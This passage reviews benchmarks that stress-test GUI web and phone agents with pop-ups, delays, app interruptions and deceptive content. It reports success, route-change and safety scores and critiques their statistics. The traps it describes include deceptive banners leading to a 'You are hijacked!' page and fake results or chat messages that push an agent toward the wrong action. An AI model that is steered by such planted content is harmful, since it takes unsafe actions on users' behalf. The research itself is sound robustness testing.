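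The table shows their four groups of disturbances, with the share of each group's successes that the agents lost.

| Group | What it affects | Examples | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When information appears | Slow loading, a sudden redirect, an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logic | What the page seems to mean | Misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behaviour | How the page responds to actions | A CAPTCHA, the on-screen keyboard | 23.1% |
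| Appearance | What the agent sees | A cookie banner, a tiny close button, blurred text | 16.0% |

Wu and colleagues tested five web agents and two phone agents. One used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others used GPT-5.5. Each agent tried each version of a task three times, and the task counted as completed if at least one try succeeded. Every agent did worse with disturbances, by 13.8% to 78.6% in relative terms.

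Relative losses can look very different from absolute ones. The best agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. That is an absolute loss of 14.2 percentage points and a relative loss of

$$\frac{85.6 - 71.4}{85.6} = 16.6\%.$$

WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. This 13.4-point loss was slightly smaller than Self-Operating Computer's, but it amounted to 42.9% of WebVoyager's much lower starting score. Self-Operating Computer would still be the better choice because it completed four times as large a share of the disturbed tasks.

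Counting the best of three attempts can also understate the loss a user would see. If all tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, an agent with a chance $p$ of success on one attempt would complete $1-(1-p)^3$ of the tasks. For Self-Operating Computer, $p$ would then be about 48% on clean pages and 34% on disturbed ones, a relative loss of 28%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these estimates are rough.

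The phone results come from few tasks. Each phone agent completed 14 of the 35 clean tasks. With disturbances, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine and AppAgent three. AppAgent's drop is too large to attribute to chance, but chance would produce a drop like Mobile-Agent-E's about one time in three if the two sets of 35 tasks were unrelated.

### A screen that changes after the agent reads it

The agent's latest observation, $o_{t-1}$, still describes the page correctly when the page is blurred or has an odd font, so a model that can read the page can act on it. But if the page changes while the agent is writing its thought, an action $a_t$ that was right for $o_{t-1}$ may be wrong by the time it is executed.

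A delay can also make the next observation misleading. If an agent presses Submit and the page looks the same two seconds later, the click may have missed or the page may still be processing it. Waiting after a miss wastes a step, while clicking again during a delay may send the form twice. Wu and colleagues say that agents need to check whether each action had its intended effect and to tell a temporary delay from a permanent failure.

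The ranking of the four groups is less certain than this explanation. The 207 tasks cover 42 kinds of disturbance, which leaves only about five tasks per kind. Incoming calls and pop-down notifications, two of the timing disturbances, reduced the success rate to zero, but they appeared only in the small phone test. One visual disturbance, a page embedded in a window on another page, also reduced it to zero. *StressWeb* (2026), another test on websites, found the largest losses when a disturbance changed the rules of interaction.

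Visual disturbances also affected some agents more than others. The three that click at screen coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5% of their successes, while the three that pick an element from the page lost 20.0% to 62.5%. But OpenManus, which reads text and gets no screenshot, lost only 6.2%. The agents differ in too many other ways for these results to show which design is more robust.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, isolated the effect of timing more directly. They ran small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it disappears, under three conditions:

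- In Paused, the task waits while the agent thinks and acts.
- In Replay, the agent sees the screen changing, but the right response stays valid until it acts.
- In Live, the agent sees the same changes at the same times, and the right response can expire.

One agent succeeded 96% of the time in Replay and 29% in Live. It received the same information in both, so the drop came from the task moving on, not from confusion caused by the changing screen.

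An agent can sometimes cope with delays without a faster model. In another task, the agent had to click a moving balloon. It chose the right balloon, but the balloon had moved by the time the click arrived. Chen and Wang kept the agent's decision and updated only the coordinates, using the newest screenshot. At the higher speeds they tested, success rose from 0% to 100% with no change in response time. This works when the target has moved but the plan is still right, but if a trading signal changes from buy to sell, the agent has to decide again.

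Long thoughts make the problem worse because the screen has more time to change. If a page changes at random moments, on average once every 30 seconds, the chance that it changes during a delay of $\tau$ seconds is $1-e^{-\tau/30}$. That is about 6% for a two-second thought and 33% for a twelve-second one.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes NightWatch, a program that monitors the screen while the agent reasons. In a colour-matching game, an agent chose the cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent chose again from the current screen.

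### How far the agent's path changed

Wu and colleagues also measured how much a disturbance changed the agent's route. They treat each step as a unit made up of the screen before it, the action and the screen after it. A judging model then lines up the clean and disturbed runs and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{Action Difference Rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{clean}}}.$$

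Here $S$ is the number of substituted steps, $D$ the number of deleted steps, $I$ the number of inserted steps, and $N_{\text{clean}}$ the length of the clean run. The result can exceed 1 if the disturbed run has many extra steps.

The earlier task of turning off comment emails might take four steps in a clean run: open settings, open Notifications, untick the box and finish. In one disturbed run, a pop-up appears at the start, and the agent closes it in two clicks and then follows the same four steps. The two extra clicks are insertions, so the rate is $2/4 = 0.5$. In another, the app freezes after the second step and the agent gives up. The two missing steps are deletions, so the rate is again 0.5, although this agent has failed.

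A large change can therefore mean that the agent found a way round the problem. Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate, 1.34, and completed more of the disturbed tasks than any other agent. AppAgent had the lowest rate, 0.79, and completed the fewest, perhaps because it tended to stop early. Visual disturbances changed the route most, with an average rate of 1.15, even though they reduced successes the least.

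Even when both runs succeeded, the average rate was 0.81. Wu and colleagues see this as instability that success rates don't capture, but some of it would probably appear without any disturbance, because agents often take different routes when they repeat a task. Applying the same measure to two clean runs would give a baseline. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the 0.81 comes from the disturbances.

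### Unsafe actions

The safety score is the share of runs in which the agent took no unsafe action and caused no unsafe result. Annotators listed what would count as unsafe for each task. The test runs on local copies, so nothing harmful can happen. Some traps lead to a page that reads "You are hijacked!"

All seven agents scored lower with disturbances than on clean tasks. Claude Computer Use had the largest drop among the web agents, from 98.6% to 78.6%. Both phone agents fell from 100%, Mobile-Agent-E to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3%.

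The disturbed versions give agents more chances to do something unsafe, such as clicking a deceptive banner, so these drops don't necessarily mean that disturbances make agents more reckless. The scores do show that agents often act unsafely when they have the chance. In one run, an agent looking for a white dress clicked a deceptive banner and reached the "hijacked" page. It searched the page's source code for "white dress", then gave up and returned to the real search box, but ran out of steps before it could finish.

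### The step limit and the judge

Each run in RealGUINoise was limited to ten steps. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within that limit, but an agent that uses four steps to escape a trap has only six left for the task. Some of the failures may therefore reflect slow recovery rather than an inability to recover. Delays may look especially harmful under a short limit if the agent uses steps to wait.

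GPT-5.5 judged success, safety and changes of route, and it was also the model behind six of the seven agents. In a pilot study, its verdicts matched people's on 94.4% of runs for success and 97.2% for safety. Those percentages correspond to 34 and 35 runs out of 36, so the sample may have been small. People checked its edit counts on runs with deliberately altered steps, but not its alignment of real runs.

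Wu and colleagues also did not compare agents with and without reasoning, so their results show how much disturbances harm agents but not whether written thoughts help.

### Interruptions in live phone apps

In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 152 tasks in eight popular Android apps, including Amazon, Facebook and the Chinese shopping app JD.com. When certain words appear on the screen, their program triggers an interruption, such as a low-battery warning, a lost connection, a crash, a permission request or an update prompt. The agent's response changes what happens next. For example, if a map app asks for the user's location, accepting opens the phone's settings page and refusing closes the app.

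The table converts the published percentages into task counts. "Lost" tasks are ones the agent completed only without interruptions, and "gained" tasks are ones it completed only with them.

| Model | Completed without interruptions | Completed with interruptions | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 49 | 14 |
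| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 55 | 5 |

A low-battery warning rarely makes a task easier, so most of the gained tasks probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. That variation must also explain some of the lost tasks. Chen and colleagues measure robustness as the share of originally completed tasks that the agent still completes, which counts every lost task as an effect of the interruption. GPT-4o scores only 66.7% on this measure, although the number of tasks it completed fell by just 12%. It lost 35 tasks and gained 22, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The splits for Qwen and AgentCPM are far too uneven to be due to chance alone.

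Many interruptions were easy to dismiss. An update prompt might offer "Install Now" and "Close", and agents usually chose "Close". When the researchers removed "Close", so that the agent had to install the update and find its way back, Qwen's robustness score fell from 96.2% to 41.3% and AgentCPM's from 82.4% to 9.3%. Testing only with pop-ups that have a close button would not reveal this weakness.

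An agent's history can also be out of date after it recovers from an interruption. In one run, the app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed Search without retyping the term. Its history showed the term as already entered, but the box now held a suggested term instead. Mouseli and Moayedi studied a file-system agent that made similar mistakes when it relied on old notes.

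### Recorded anomalies

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) took the static approach. Its dataset contains 5,318 recorded tasks from 392 websites and desktop programs, and 200 of the tasks include an anomaly. The seven kinds of anomaly are failed actions, login pages, CAPTCHAs, advertisements, cookie banners, slow loading and lost connections. Besides the usual actions, the agent can wait or ask a person for help.

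The researchers tested five models on 302 ordinary tasks and 197 with anomalies. To complete a task, the model had to match the recorded action and position at every step.

| Model | Whole tasks, ordinary | Whole tasks, anomalies | Correct actions, ordinary | Correct actions, anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.6% | 4.7% | 35.4% | 28.9% |
| CogAgent-9B | 14.4% | 2.1% | 33.1% | 23.5% |
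| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 0% | 56.3% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.3% | 0% | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 50.6% | 45.2% |

The number of tasks the specialised agents completed fell by more than half, but UI-TARS located elements about as accurately as before (61.8% compared with 62.3%). It failed because it chose the wrong actions. When a login page appeared during a task on the site 58.com, it proposed clicking "58.com", which would have led back to the login page. GPT-4o chose the right action much more often but almost never located the element, so its task scores are a poor measure of how it handles anomalies.

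The anomalous tasks in GUI-Robust are different tasks from the ordinary ones, so they may be harder for reasons other than the anomalies. The smaller UI-TARS lost 78% of its successes on GUI-Robust, while UI-TARS-1.5-72B lost 22% in D-GARA, where an agent can try again after a bad response to a pop-up. These figures are not directly comparable because the model sizes and tasks differ.

### Chain-of-thought and distraction in 2024

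In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct early evidence on reasoning. They made 1,198 screenshots, each with a distraction: a pop-up, a fake search result, a fake product or a chat message suggesting a different action. For each screenshot, the model chose one next action, which they classified as correct, distracted or invalid (not available).

With the direct prompt, the model saw the goal and the screenshot and chose an action. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it first listed everything it could click, without seeing the goal, and then used the list to choose. This narrow form of reasoning helps the model read the screen but doesn't prompt it to consider whether a pop-up is relevant to the task.

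Each cell below shows the result with the direct prompt, then with chain-of-thought.

| Distraction | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, distracted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 86.6 / 38.3 | 6.5 / 16.1 | 77.3 / 42.6 | 11.9 / 17.0 |
| Fake search result | 94.0 / 86.8 | 2.4 / 4.4 | 93.6 / 76.7 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Fake product | 92.1 / 93.8 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 78.4 / 89.2 | 21.6 / 10.8 |
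| Chat message | 24.6 / 25.5 | 19.1 / 13.6 | 22.7 / 16.4 | 20.0 / 21.8 |

Chain-of-thought did the most harm with pop-ups. The strong models listed buttons beside the pop-up as clickable and then tried to use them without closing the pop-up first, so their invalid actions rose more than their distracted ones. In a live app, such a click would often do nothing, and the agent could close the pop-up at its next step.

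Some weaker models showed the trade-off more clearly. When Qwen-VL-Plus listed the elements first on screens with pop-ups, it got better at finding buttons, and its invalid actions fell from 68.9% to 8.1%. But it usually chose the wrong button, and its distracted actions rose from 27.1% to 76.9%.

Better perception did not stop GPT-4o from being distracted either. When the researchers gave it the complete list of available actions, it made almost no invalid choices on pop-ups, but it followed the distraction 26.0% of the time, up from 6.5% with the direct prompt. With fake products, however, chain-of-thought made both GPT-4o and Claude less likely to be distracted, so reasoning did not always increase distraction.

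### Newer models under interruption

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* They ran 16 models on 236 live phone tasks, with and without ten kinds of trap. As in RealGUINoise, a task counted as completed if one of three attempts succeeded. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 74.2% of tasks without traps and an average of 66.5% with them, while people's completion rate barely changed, from 94.1% to 93.4%.

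Four of the models come in an Instruct version and a Thinking version. The table shows how many percentage points each version lost, with the Instruct version first.

| Model | All ten traps, average | Unexpected windows and alerts | One false or outdated screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.9 / 8.8 | 17.0 / 11.9 | 6.8 / 16.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.8 / 6.1 | 14.0 / 3.4 | 10.6 / 14.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 4.3 / 4.4 | 9.7 / 13.1 | 6.7 / 7.6 |
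| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 5.8 / 7.1 | 10.1 / 9.3 | 11.0 / 17.0 |

On average, the Thinking versions lost about as much as the Instruct versions. They started from higher scores, so they still did as well or better under the traps. With unexpected windows, the closest match to the 2024 pop-ups, three of the four Thinking versions lost less. The finding that chain-of-thought makes pop-ups more harmful therefore doesn't seem to carry over to these models. They were trained to reason and could recover over several steps, whereas the 2024 models followed a fixed prompt and were allowed only one action.

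The last column shows the opposite pattern. In this trap, the researchers showed the agent a wrong screenshot for one step, then removed it from the history but kept the agent's written response. All four Thinking versions lost more points than their Instruct counterparts, possibly because an agent that writes more about a false screen has more misleading text to read later. This pattern needs confirmation, since the differences are modest for tests of 236 tasks and two of the four are under four points.

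As with the earlier Qwen3-VL scores, differences in training could explain any of these gaps. A better test would run one model with reasoning on and off under the same interruptions. Zhang, Gao and Xu made that comparison on phones, but without interruptions. The test would also have to keep the app running while the model reasons, because pausing it would hide the effects of the delay. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) labels each phone task with the abilities it requires, which could help show whether reasoning improves planning but weakens other abilities.
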